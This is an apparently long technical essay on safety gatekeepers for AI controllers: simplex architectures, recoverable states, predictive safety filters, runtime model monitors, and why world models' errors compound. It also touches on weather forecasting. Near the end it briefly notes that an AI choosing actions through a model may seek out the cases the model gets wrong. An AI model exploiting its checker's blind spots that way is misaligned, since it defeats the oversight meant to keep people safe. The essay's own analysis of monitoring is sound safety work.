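Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 m away, and the gatekeeper checks its actions every half second. If the gatekeeper only verifies that the car won't hit the obstacle before the next check, it will let the car continue at that speed. At the next check the car will be 20 m from the obstacle, but it needs at least 25 m to stop, so nothing can then prevent the crash. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a state can satisfy every constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable.

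A car that slows at a steady rate a from speed v stops over a distance of v²/(2a). From 20 m/s, that is 25 m at 8 m/s² and about 33 m at 6 m/s². The gatekeeper also has to add the distance the car covers in the half second before the fallback can brake.

| Action during the next half second | Distance needed if the car slows at 8 m/s² | Distance needed if the car slows at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 25 m | 33 m |
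| Hold speed | 35 m | 43 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 39 m | 49 m |

Suppose the brakes achieve 8 m/s² on average but sometimes only 6. A gatekeeper that used the average would let the car hold its speed with the obstacle 35 m away. The fallback would then start braking 25 m from the obstacle, and if the brakes achieved only 6 m/s², the car would hit it at 10 m/s. The check therefore has to use the lowest rate the brakes might achieve, which is an over-approximation of only one number.

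Even after accelerating, the car comes to rest about four seconds after the check. The model must predict those four seconds correctly at every check, but it never has to predict the rest of the journey. The check horizon h depends on how long the fallback takes to reach safety, not on the sequence length n.

### Guarantees that expire

Dickson expected guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that this would do little harm to the approach, because developers can renew a short guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time. When that time runs out, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for another period. A shorter period is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one.

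Shutting a system down isn't always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA likewise pairs a main policy, whose guarantee covers a finite horizon, with a backup that performs worse but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. The thesis also suggests using the verifier during training, so that the main policy's options exclude any action the verifier would reject.

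### The simplex architecture

Ammann uses the *black-box simplex architecture* as an example of how short checks can support a long run. In her description, an advanced controller runs the system while a more conservative baseline controller stands by. It is enough to verify that the advanced controller keeps the system in states from which the baseline can recover, without verifying that the advanced controller itself is safe. A gatekeeper checks two steps ahead. If the second step would take the system out of the recoverable states, the baseline takes over after the first.

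In the braking example, with a worst-case deceleration of 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s is recoverable as long as the obstacle is at least 33 m away. If the obstacle is 50 m away, one more step brings the car to 40 m, but two would bring it to 30 m, too close to stop. The baseline therefore takes over at 40 m and stops the car with about 7 m to spare.

Two steps are enough only if engineers already know which states are recoverable and have proved that the baseline works from all of them. A simple formula gives the answer for a car and a wall. For nonlinear systems there is no direct way to build such a baseline, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as cars and aircraft under computer control). Ammann's description is closer to the older Simplex architecture,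 which relies on a trusted baseline. In the black-box version, the baseline can be wrong too. Safety rests on a decision module, which stores a complete backup plan and works like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe, for example with the car at a standstill.
3. The decision module checks that the plan is *permanently safe*. The system must stay within its limits throughout the plan, and also forever afterwards if it keeps repeating the last command, whatever disturbances the model allows.
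4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module moves on to the next.

The safety proof shows that the system always has a permanently safe plan, whatever the two controllers do. The system starts with one, and after it executes a command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe. The module replaces a plan only with another permanently safe one.

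A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller keeps full control if recovery is possible after every command it proposes, the baseline always finds a permanently safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every such plan.

### Robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in simulations. In one, 12 robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Ten times, the module rejected a proposed plan and used the stored one instead. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

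The other tests used a detailed flight model of the F-16 fighter, with 16 state variables per aircraft. All the aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The researchers compared the full architecture, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, with a baseline of neural networks on their own. These networks were derived from a collision-avoidance system that engineers had mostly analysed for two aircraft at a time.

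| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on much longer detours than necessary. With 15 aircraft, the architecture produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

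The half-foot margin shows how closely the result depends on the model. The decision module predicted the flights with the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the module can compensate for bad controllers, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong. In practice, the model's errors would have to fit within the buffer between 1,500 feet and the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. A test with seven robots did include sensor errors and disturbances, and computing the possible positions took about 2 milliseconds. But uncertainty about the robots' speeds made the sets of possible positions grow over the course of the plan, because a fixed list of commands can't correct for drift.

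Computing time also limits how far ahead the system can simulate. On a laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If one processor simulated all 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Without faster code or many processors, a real system would stay safe but would keep falling back on its stored plan.

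### Why today's check leaves a safe choice tomorrow

The black-box simplex proof works because each plan leaves a valid plan for the next step. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. They use it mainly in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state.

The usual way to get recursive feasibility is to make every plan end in a *control-invariant* set. From any state in such a set, some permitted action keeps the system inside it. For a car, the set could be all the states in which it is stopped clear of obstacles, because a stopped car can stay stopped. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why this works. After taking the first action, the controller can keep the rest of the plan and add one action at the end that keeps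 the system in the set, which gives it a valid plan for the next step. It may find a better plan, but it doesn't have to. Without the requirement to end in such a set, a 12-step plan could avoid violations for all 12 steps and still leave the controller with no acceptable thirteenth action.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, applied this idea to learned controllers with a *predictive safety filter*. The filter searches for a plan that ends in a known safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learned controller proposes. If a valid plan can start with exactly the proposed action, the filter passes it unchanged. If the filter finds no valid plan, the system follows the rest of the last valid plan, and a simple controller then keeps it in the safe set. When the model's parameters are uncertain, the filter tightens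 the limits along the plan so that the real system stays within the true limits at all times with at least a chosen probability.

The safe set can be small, because the filter plans a route to it from much further away. The alternative is to work out all the recoverable states in advance, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values for each of the F-16's 16 variables, a grid would have 10¹⁶ points.

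Even a small control-invariant set can be hard to find. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) calls these sets extremely challenging, if not impossible, to compute for nonlinear systems. Engineers can use states of rest instead, but this may drastically reduce the states from which the controller can operate. For example, a car that plans only two seconds ahead and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within its plan only from 12 m/s or less, so the gatekeeper would block any higher speed.

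The simple argument also assumes an exact model and constraints that don't change. But a gust of wind can push the system to a state from which no valid plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a safety filter fail in this way. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This remedy suits constraints that can be broken briefly with little damage, such as a limit on room temperature, much better than it suits a minimum distance between aircraft.

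### Checking that the model still holds

Engineers can also monitor whether the real system behaves as the model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a monitor from the model, with a proof that connects the monitor to the safety guarantee.

Before deployment, engineers prove that every run of the model from the permitted starting states is safe. ModelPlex then derives a formula that is true of two successive measurements only if the model could have produced the second from the first. While the system runs, a computer checks the formula against the actual measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that if the formula is true, the safety proof also covers the new state. If it is false, the proof no longer applies and the fallback takes over.

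For example, if the model predicts that full braking slows the car at 6 to 9 m/s², half a second of full braking from 20 m/s should bring the speed down to between 15.5 and 17 m/s. A reading of 16 m/s passes, but a reading of 18 m/s fails because it means the car is slowing at only 4 m/s².

Monitors in simplex systems mainly check that the controller's commands are safe. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors also check the rest of the model and are proved correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs down to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on ordinary commercial robots. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check during operation.

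A monitor also has to act before a violation happens. A program can stop when it detects one, but Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a physical machine can't go back and try something else. If the rule is to stay at least a foot away from other cars, the monitor has to check the stopping distance at the current speed.

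Their theorems treat bad commands and bad models differently. If the controller chooses a command that the model doesn't permit, the fallback can replace it before it takes effect, so the system is guaranteed to stay safe. If the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only at the next measurement. Under the theorem for this case, the system would have stayed safe, according to the model, if the fallback had taken over when the departure began. If the monitor first detects a slippery road when a car brakes 33 m from an obstacle and slows at only 4 m/s², the car will still hit the obstacle at more than 11 m/s. The monitor helps only if it detects the slippery road earlier, for instance from slight wheel slip in normal driving.

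Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called run-time monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless" if people really believed they had a guarantee. That isn't quite fair, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor tests the condition. But the condition can fail between measurements, and the system then depends on its safety margin until the next one.

### When the fallback shares the model's mistakes

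The most serious objection is that engineers usually verify the fallback with the same model as everything else. If the model overestimates the brakes, the gatekeeper will approve actions that are too risky and also overestimate the fallback's ability to rescue the car. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose model loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of sight. The model predicts a clear path, the robot takes it, and the robot may have too little time to stop when the obstacle reappears. A backup plan from the same model would have run into the same obstacle. The survey also warns that systems which use shared components to choose and evaluate actions can get both wrong at once.

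Mehmood and colleagues accept this dependence on the model, because conventional verification needs an accurate model too. Dalrymple and colleagues handle it better in their example of a self-driving car, where the backup has a narrower specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The main model might predict what each driver nearby will do, while the backup's model assumes only a minimum braking rate and a maximum speed for other cars. The recoverability check then only has to be right about what the proposed action can do before the fallback takes over and what the fallback can do afterwards, so the AI's other beliefs about traffic can be wrong without making the check unsound. But both models may depend on the same sensors, in which case an error in the estimated state would affect both.

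### When there is nowhere safe to stop

A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a ventilator has to keep running while a patient depends on it. A grid battery can go idle at any moment, but doing so may overload a line if the operator is relying on its two megawatts to get through the evening peak. If hundreds of batteries used the same monitor, one unusual reading could make them all go idle together. An AI agent that works on a computer can always stop, but stopping doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email.

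The fallback doesn't have to end at rest. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross, which gives people time to intervene. This is safe only until the fuel runs low, but an hour may be enough if someone on the ground can use it. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends plans that keep stable intermediate states, reversible actions and alternative routes available. A gatekeeper could apply the same principle to the battery by always keeping enough charge to cover the evening peak.

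The fallback also has to work quickly, because the model must be accurate for as long as recovery takes. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), which compares classical simplified models with learned world models, gives a certified prediction horizon of tens of seconds for the classical approach. Learned models can produce much longer rollouts, but without certificates. Tens of seconds is plenty of time to stop a car. If an AI managed an epidemic, its fallback might be a lockdown that takes weeks to reduce infections, so each check would need a forecast of several weeks.

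### Harm beyond the horizon

A check that looks only a few seconds ahead can't detect harm that appears next month. Recoverability largely solves this problem for harms that the model and the specification cover, because every backup plan ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely. It doesn't protect against other harms, including slow ones in variables that the model leaves out.

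*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that merges a little assertively. It hits nobody and could have stopped at any time, but the drivers behind it brake one after another, and the disturbance spreads. A car that always waits can also cause trouble, by creating a deadlock or provoking other drivers. A longer prediction horizon alone doesn't solve these problems. The paper recommends that systems also keep a record of failures, near misses and recoveries, including which assumptions proved wrong, and use it to revise the model.

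*SafePred* (2026) proposes making two predictions for every action an AI agent takes on a computer. A language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and, separately, the likely long-term consequences, without simulating the steps in between. This can catch a delayed harm that a one-step check would miss, but the long-term prediction is a guess with no bound on its error.

World-model predictions get worse the further ahead they look. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language models as world models for predicting whether actions are risky. Beyond the first prediction horizon, several of them caught a much smaller share of the risky cases, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Overall accuracy can stay high when a model misses risky actions, because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that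 calls every action safe is right 95% of the time.

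## The case for learning models that stay accurate longer

Frequent measurements and short look-aheads both work around a model whose predictions soon go wrong. Many machine-learning researchers would rather fix the model, and they think the usual training method causes part of the problem. In training, the model learns to predict the next state from a true state in recorded data. In a rollout, it soon has to predict from its own earlier output, which may look unlike anything in the training data. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a paper about a driving simulator, calls this mismatch *exposure bias*.

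The mismatch can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the growth factor L is 1, and the one-step error is at most 0.1 when the model starts from a true state but 0.3 when it starts from its own prediction. An engineer who measured only the first figure would expect an error of at most 1.2 after twelve steps, but it could reach 3.4. Better training might reduce the 0.3 to 0.1, but it can't change how fast the real system amplifies errors, so it won't make the weather predictable a year ahead.

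### Training on the model's own predictions

In 2015 Arun Venkatraman and colleagues proposed a method called Data as Demonstrator. *New Results on Multi-Step Traffic Flow Prediction* (2018) describes the training loop of a later version. The engineer trains an ordinary model, runs it along recorded sequences, and adds its predictions to the training data, each paired with what really happened next. The engineer then retrains it, repeats these steps several times, and keeps whichever model does best on separate data.

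Suppose a power line warmed from 80 °C to 82 °C in five minutes, but the model had predicted 81 °C for the first reading. An ordinary model would carry the extra degree forward and predict 83 °C. The new training example pairs the predicted 81 °C with the recorded 82 °C, so the model learns to bring its predictions back towards the recorded temperatures. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) credits this approach with better results in practice. Erik Talvitie developed similar training for reinforcement learning in papers from 2014 and 2017, and called the resulting models self-correcting.

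A model can correct only errors that it can tell apart from real states. To the model, a battery that really holds 41 megawatt-hours looks the same as one that holds 40 but was wrongly predicted to hold 41. If training teaches the model to pull 41 down towards 40, it will be wrong whenever the charge really is 41. The traffic researchers partly solved this problem by telling the model how many steps it had already predicted, so that it could correct more strongly later in a rollout. This helps if the predictions always drift in the same direction, but not if they are equally likely to be too high or too low.

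In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues took a more cautious approach. They started many short rollouts from states that the real system had visited, instead of trying to make long ones accurate, and used the results to train a controller. In their analysis, a longer rollout accumulates more model error, but a shorter one stays closer to recorded behavior and reveals less about what a new controller would do. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.1, the error bound is 0.6 after five steps and 116 after fifty. Ten five-step rollouts are therefore far more accurate than one of fifty steps, but none of them can show a result that takes fifty steps to appear.

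### Hierarchical forcing in robot models

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. Its model compresses a robot's camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the last few states and the robot's actions. During training, the input starts as a window of true latent states. After each prediction the window moves forward one place, so predictions gradually replace the true states until none are left. Each time, the training compares the model's output at every position in the window with the recorded truth. The researchers call this training method *hierarchical forcing*.

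The researchers tested it on ten recordings left out of the training data. Each model predicted 100 steps of robot motion, five at a time, and the researchers turned the predictions back into images to compare them with the real ones. They also trained a controller inside each model and measured how often it completed its tasks. The table converts their image scores from decibels into approximate error ratios.

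| Training method | Squared image error at the last step, relative to hierarchical forcing | Controller's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| True states only | 9.3 | 61.4% |
| Own predictions, compared only at the newest position | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Hierarchical forcing | 1 | 71.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the model's own predictions, and comparing every position added a little more. Cutting the image error to about a ninth raised the controllers' success rate by only ten percentage points.

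The trade-off Janner described also appears in this work. The imagined rollouts covered only 50 steps, so those that started early in a task often ended before the robot could succeed and gave the controller no useful feedback. Tang and colleagues therefore started rollouts near the end of each task at first and moved the starting points earlier as training went on. They leave rollouts of whole tasks to future work.

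### Video models that train on their own output

A robot's recorded actions led to one recorded future, so a model's prediction can be checked against it. *iMaC* (2026), which similarly trains a robot model on its own rollouts, points out that video generators lack this advantage. Many different videos fit the same text prompt, so no single continuation is correct.

Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, solves this by scoring the whole video. The model generates the video in short chunks, each based on the chunks it has already generated. Training uses a second model, the teacher, to measure how far the result is from the range of videos the teacher has learned to produce, and reduces that distance. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that the method treats earlier chunks as fixed while adjusting the current one, because calculating how every chunk affects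 all the later ones would take too much computation. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) does calculate these effects through the complete rollout, but its rollouts are short, growing from 8 to 32 steps during training.

A simpler alternative, diffusion forcing, keeps the true frames but adds a random amount of noise to each. According to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), this teaches the model to work from partly corrupted input.

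NVIDIA uses Self Forcing in its driving simulator. Later results contradict its paper's claim that the method eliminates compounding errors. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that colours still shift and images still blur when the training conditions match those of a rollout, so a mismatch between the two can't be the only cause. *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) identifies another cause. The teacher has to evaluate each new chunk together with the flawed chunks before it, so its feedback becomes less reliable as flaws accumulate. Using a teacher trained on individual chunks gave much better images beyond the length of the training videos.

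Longer training rollouts also take more compute. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of these methods, says developers have to balance rollout length against compute and the range of situations covered. One successor, Self-Forcing++, generates long videos but sends only short windows from them to the teacher. Another, *LongForcing* (2026), produced interactive rollouts of up to 24 hours, though these were qualitative stress tests. The paper warns that accumulated errors can make a simulated world less responsive to actions and less consistent with physics, as well as worse-looking.

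A gatekeeper needs accurate predictions, but this training rewards videos for being plausible. A video in which a car stops in time and one in which it hits the car ahead may be equally plausible, and matching the teacher's range of videos doesn't favour the one that would really happen. In DreamerV3's rollouts, the walking figure's gait looked the same at every level of friction, which shows that a smooth prediction can hide an error. Removing blur and colour shifts could make a gatekeeper less safe, because they are signs that a rollout has gone wrong.

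### Predicting a whole stretch at once

A model that predicts many steps at once never has to use its own output as input. Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tests such a model on simulated walking and running robots. The model uses diffusion, starting with random noise and gradually refining it into a whole sequence of future states and rewards.

Ding trained controllers for nine tasks on data from this model and from conventional one-step models. The controllers trained with the diffusion model earned 44% more reward. As the rollouts got longer, performance with the one-step model soon collapsed, but performance with the diffusion model held up even at 31 steps. Ding also tested a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which still produces its sequence one piece at a time. The diffusion model outperformed it by 37.5%.

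These figures measure the controllers' performance, which is only indirect evidence of the predictions' accuracy. The model also can't predict what a particular twelve-step plan would do, because it receives the first action but not the later ones. Its other inputs are the current state and the total reward that the rest of the run should earn. If a gatekeeper requested a high-reward future, the model would generate events that usually accompany high rewards, which might not include an accident caused by the plan. PolyGRAD, a related model in Ding's comparison, takes the whole sequence of actions as input, which is closer to what a gatekeeper needs.

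Predicting all the steps at once also doesn't correct errors in the starting state. If the system doubles any difference in its starting state over ten steps, even a perfect ten-step model will double the error in the gatekeeper's estimate of that state. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* says that models trained separately for each future step only partly avoid the compounding problem.

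### Listing the changes instead of rewriting the state

World models that work in language can predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once and still account for each action. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* trains a language model to read a written description of the current state and a complete list of planned actions. The model then lists what each action changes, and ordinary code applies those changes to the description. Facts that no action affects stay the same because the model doesn't have to rewrite them.

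In one test, CEO-Bench, models had to predict figures such as cash and subscriber numbers for a simulated company. One step ahead, the model that listed changes scored 94 out of 100, and a model that predicted one step at a time scored 92. Ten steps ahead, they scored 82 and 72. Repeating the last known figures scored 90 at one step and 59 at ten. Some of the advantage came from extra training. When the researchers trained both kinds of model the same way, the average gap was only about 3 points.

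In a set of text adventure games, the better model depended on how far ahead it had to predict. After one step, a step-by-step model working from the raw history predicted the player's score with an average error of 0.22 points, compared with 1.28 for the model that listed changes. After 20 steps, the step-by-step model's error was 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the other model. A gatekeeper that looks only a few steps ahead would do better with the step-by-step model.

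In the experiment with the planted false fact, the researchers wrote into the simulated company's starting description that an outside event was costing the company $5,000 a week. They then measured how many points each model's score fell.

| Model | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 8.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Listing changes, after initial training | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
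| Listing changes, after full training | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

An irrelevant false entry had almost no effect on any of the models, so the damage came from the content of the false fact. But feedback can't explain the whole difference between the models, because the fully trained model already lost 5 points less than the step-by-step one at one step ahead, before any model had reused a prediction. The trend over more steps is better evidence of feedback, because the damage grew in the step-by-step model and faded in the others.

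The experiment can't show whether the ten-step forecast hardly changed because the model detected that the entry was false or because it gives little weight to entries of this kind. If the weekly loss had been real, a forecast that hardly changed would have overestimated the company's cash.

Another test checked whether the models' predictions respond to actions. The researchers followed companies with the same history under different strategies, such as rapid growth or cutting costs, to see whether each prediction was closest to the outcome of the strategy it was made for. The model that listed changes did slightly but reliably better than a forecasting program that had no information about the company's strategy. Two models that worked from the raw history did worse than that program, although their average accuracy was respectable. A gatekeeper that used either of them might give much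 the same verdict on a safe plan and a dangerous one.

### World models written as programs

If people can state the rules of a system, a language model can turn them into an ordinary program that makes the predictions. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tests this in three small simulated worlds, including a software project in which the number of new bugs depends on how much untidy code has built up. The researchers accept a program only if, on a set of test cases, it runs without errors and meets a list of conditions, such as a quantity never falling below zero. A second language model can also compare the program with the written rules.

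The programs matched the true simulation exactly in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. When the same language model predicted each state directly, it made at least one error in every rollout, and in two of the worlds its first error came at about the second step on average. This was a small model running on a laptop, and a stronger one would go more steps before its first error. But even a model with 99% accuracy at each step would complete only 82% of such rollouts without an error.

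The programs were also much faster. In the software-project world, they simulated about 15,000 steps per second, while the language model needed about three seconds per step. A twelve-step check would take less than a thousandth of a second with the program and about 36 seconds with the language model.

A program follows its own rules exactly, but the rules can be wrong. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weaker language model to write the programs, their automatic checks accepted every one, although none handled all the cases correctly. They acknowledge that the checks show only that a program meets the stated conditions. A program that meets them will still be wrong if they leave something out.

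In the earlier example of the leaking battery, a program that ignores the leak can still pass its checks by keeping the charge between empty and full. After a day, its prediction will be about 2.9 megawatt-hours too high. The program adds no errors of its own, but it doesn't reduce this one.

Such a mistake is easier to find in a program than in a neural network. An engineer who reads the program can see that it has no term for losses and add one. This approach works only for worlds whose state fits in a list of named quantities. Turning camera images or sensor readings into those quantities is a separate task, with its own errors.

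### Keeping track of a computer

An AI agent that works on a computer would need a gatekeeper that can predict what the agent's commands will do. Alibaba's Qwen team has trained language models for this kind of prediction on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), read everything that has happened in a session and predict what the computer will show after the next action. They cover seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, software projects, websites and desktop programs.

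Some of the tests measure how well a model remembers earlier changes. For example, an agent writes a file and reads it again many turns later, and a program checks whether the predicted output contains the new text. The larger Qwen model passed 51% of these tests in terminals, 57% in software projects and on the desktop, and 82% on websites. General-purpose models did about as well in terminals, where the highest score was 56%. Special training raised the Qwen model's score in software projects from 32% to 57%, but its score on phone screens fell from 74% to 65%.

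The researchers chose turns that depend on earlier changes, so these models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary turns, and newer models may do better on both kinds. But the tests leave out the main difficulty of a rollout, because the model always received the true history of the session. A gatekeeper looking several commands ahead would have to add the model's own predictions to that history. If the model wrongly predicted that a backup would succeed, for instance, the gatekeeper might then approve deleting the original files.

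For many commands, the gatekeeper can do better than predict the result, because it can run them on a copy of the machine and look. It can't do this with a bank transfer or a company's private system it has no way to copy. The Qwen team gives irreversible operations and private systems as reasons to build learned simulators, and these are also the cases where a wrong prediction could do the most damage.

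### What a gatekeeper can use

None of these results bounds the worst case. Tang and colleagues tested their image predictions on ten recordings. Even if the error had stayed below some limit in all ten, the true chance of exceeding it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The 24 exact rollouts by Schwoebel and colleagues came from only three programs, one for each world, so they are weak evidence of how often a language model will write a correct program. An average also doesn't show how the model does in rare situations, and an AI that uses the model to choose its actions may seek out the cases the model gets wrong.

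*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from July 2026, groups the remedies for compounding error into three families. Some models predict compact latent states instead of images. Others estimate their own uncertainty and keep rollouts short when it is high. The rest use self-correcting training, or plan at several timescales and return regularly to real observations. The roadmap concludes that none of them removes the problem. Its goal, more modest than perfect prediction, is for errors to stay bounded and for the model's stated uncertainty to match them for as long as a planner needs.

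Supporters of better models can reply that accuracy helps even when another method supplies the guarantee. Conformal prediction, for example, can supply a bound that is usually narrower when the model is more accurate, though the assumptions behind the bound still have to hold. A more accurate model also leaves less error for the other methods to handle. In the earlier example of tube-based control, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 megawatt-hours would halve the battery's margin around its plan, from 0.2 to 0.1. In the twelve-step check with L = 1.1 and a starting error of 0.2, it would reduce the error bound from 2.8 to 1.7. The gatekeeper could then approve more actions, work with less frequent measurements, or rely on slower fallbacks, such as shutting down a chemical plant in stages.

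I think this is right, provided that the errors shrink in the quantities that matter for safety.

A pedestrian far down the road fills only a tiny part of a camera image, so a video model could halve its average image error and still put the pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb.

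## What weather forecasting shows about continual correction

Weather forecasters have spent decades collecting evidence on whether fresh measurements can control error in a large chaotic system. They correct their models several times a day and soon find out how wrong each forecast was. These corrections have kept errors from building up over tens of thousands of cycles, but they haven't let forecasters predict individual weather systems a month ahead.

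### One forecast cycle

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts for the weather services of its member countries. It receives about 800 million observations a day, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, in *From space to forecast*, and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. A cycle goes like this:

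1. A short forecast from the previous cycle gives a first guess of the weather over a 12-hour window.
2. The system compares this guess with the observations from the window, each at the time of measurement.
3. 4D-Var adjusts the state at the start of the window to find the best compromise between the first guess and the observations.
4. The corrected state, called the *analysis*, is the starting point for a new forecast of up to 15 days. A short forecast from it also becomes the next first guess.

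Many observations arrive late, so ECMWF runs two linked analyses. A quick one with an 8-hour window starts the forecasts that users receive. A slower one with a 12-hour window runs later to include the late data, and it supplies the first guess for the next analysis. ECMWF's 2026 schedule has four analyses a day, and the midnight one reaches users at 05:40. The UK's Met Office (2025) corrects its global model every six hours and its regional model every hour.

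The analysis contains about a billion numbers. Even if the system used all 60 million observations, each 12-hour window would supply only about three observations for every hundred numbers. The rest has to come from the first guess and the physics in the model. For example, humidity readings an hour apart contain information about the wind that moved the moist air.

This reliance on the model can carry the model's errors into the analysis. In a history of its first fifty years of data assimilation, ECMWF describes how temperatures in the stratosphere kept drifting because 4D-Var assumed the model was perfect. The drift shrank once 4D-Var estimated the model's error along with the state. ECMWF also runs several analyses in parallel with slightly altered observations and model states. Where these analyses differ, for instance near a developing cyclone, the system gives less weight to its first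 guess and more to the observations.

### What the skill record shows

A standard test of forecast skill uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up. Forecasters correlate the predicted departures from normal for the time of year with the actual ones. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the number of days before the correlation drops below 0.85 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

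| | 2002 | 2022 | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's operational forecasts | 5.0 days | 6.3 days | 0.65 days |
| Forecasts from a fixed system (ERA5) | 5.5 days | 5.9 days | 0.2 days |

ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF produced it by running one version of its model and assimilation method on decades of old observations, so its forecasts improved between 2002 and 2022 because the observations did. ECMWF therefore credits about 0.2 days per decade to better observations and the other 0.45 to the model and assimilation method combined.

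The split is approximate, and it can't separate the model's contribution from that of assimilation. But ECMWF attributes one jump in forecast skill, between 2018 and 2020, mainly to assimilation. Its system had started to accept observations that arrived while the 4D-Var assimilation calculation was running.

Forecasts for the southern hemisphere show how much accuracy depends on observations. In the early 2000s, Simmons and Hollingsworth reported in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts had gained about a day of lead time in ten years in the northern hemisphere and about as much in three years in the southern hemisphere. Before satellites, observations of the southern oceans were so sparse that a better model or assimilation method would have helped only marginally.

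Progress has slowed from its earlier rate of about a day per decade, even though the number of satellite instruments has risen enormously. Slow progress is unsurprising because the predictability time depends on the logarithm of the starting error. If errors double every two days, each extra 1.3 days requires a 36% cut in the remaining starting error.

The forecasting record is much more encouraging about the sequence length n. Even at two corrections a day, ECMWF has made more than 20,000 since it introduced 4D-Var in 1997. Each started from the result of an earlier one, yet forecasts are better now than in 1997. If errors in the analysis had accumulated from cycle to cycle, forecast skill would have collapsed long ago. Modigliani and colleagues say that without assimilation, skill would quickly decline until forecasts were little better than local climate averages.

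### Forecast models that learn from data

ECMWF began operating a learned model, AIFS, in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based model's for forecasts from a few days to about two weeks ahead. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS can forecast 12 to 24 hours further ahead with the same accuracy. The physics-based system took roughly a decade to improve that much.

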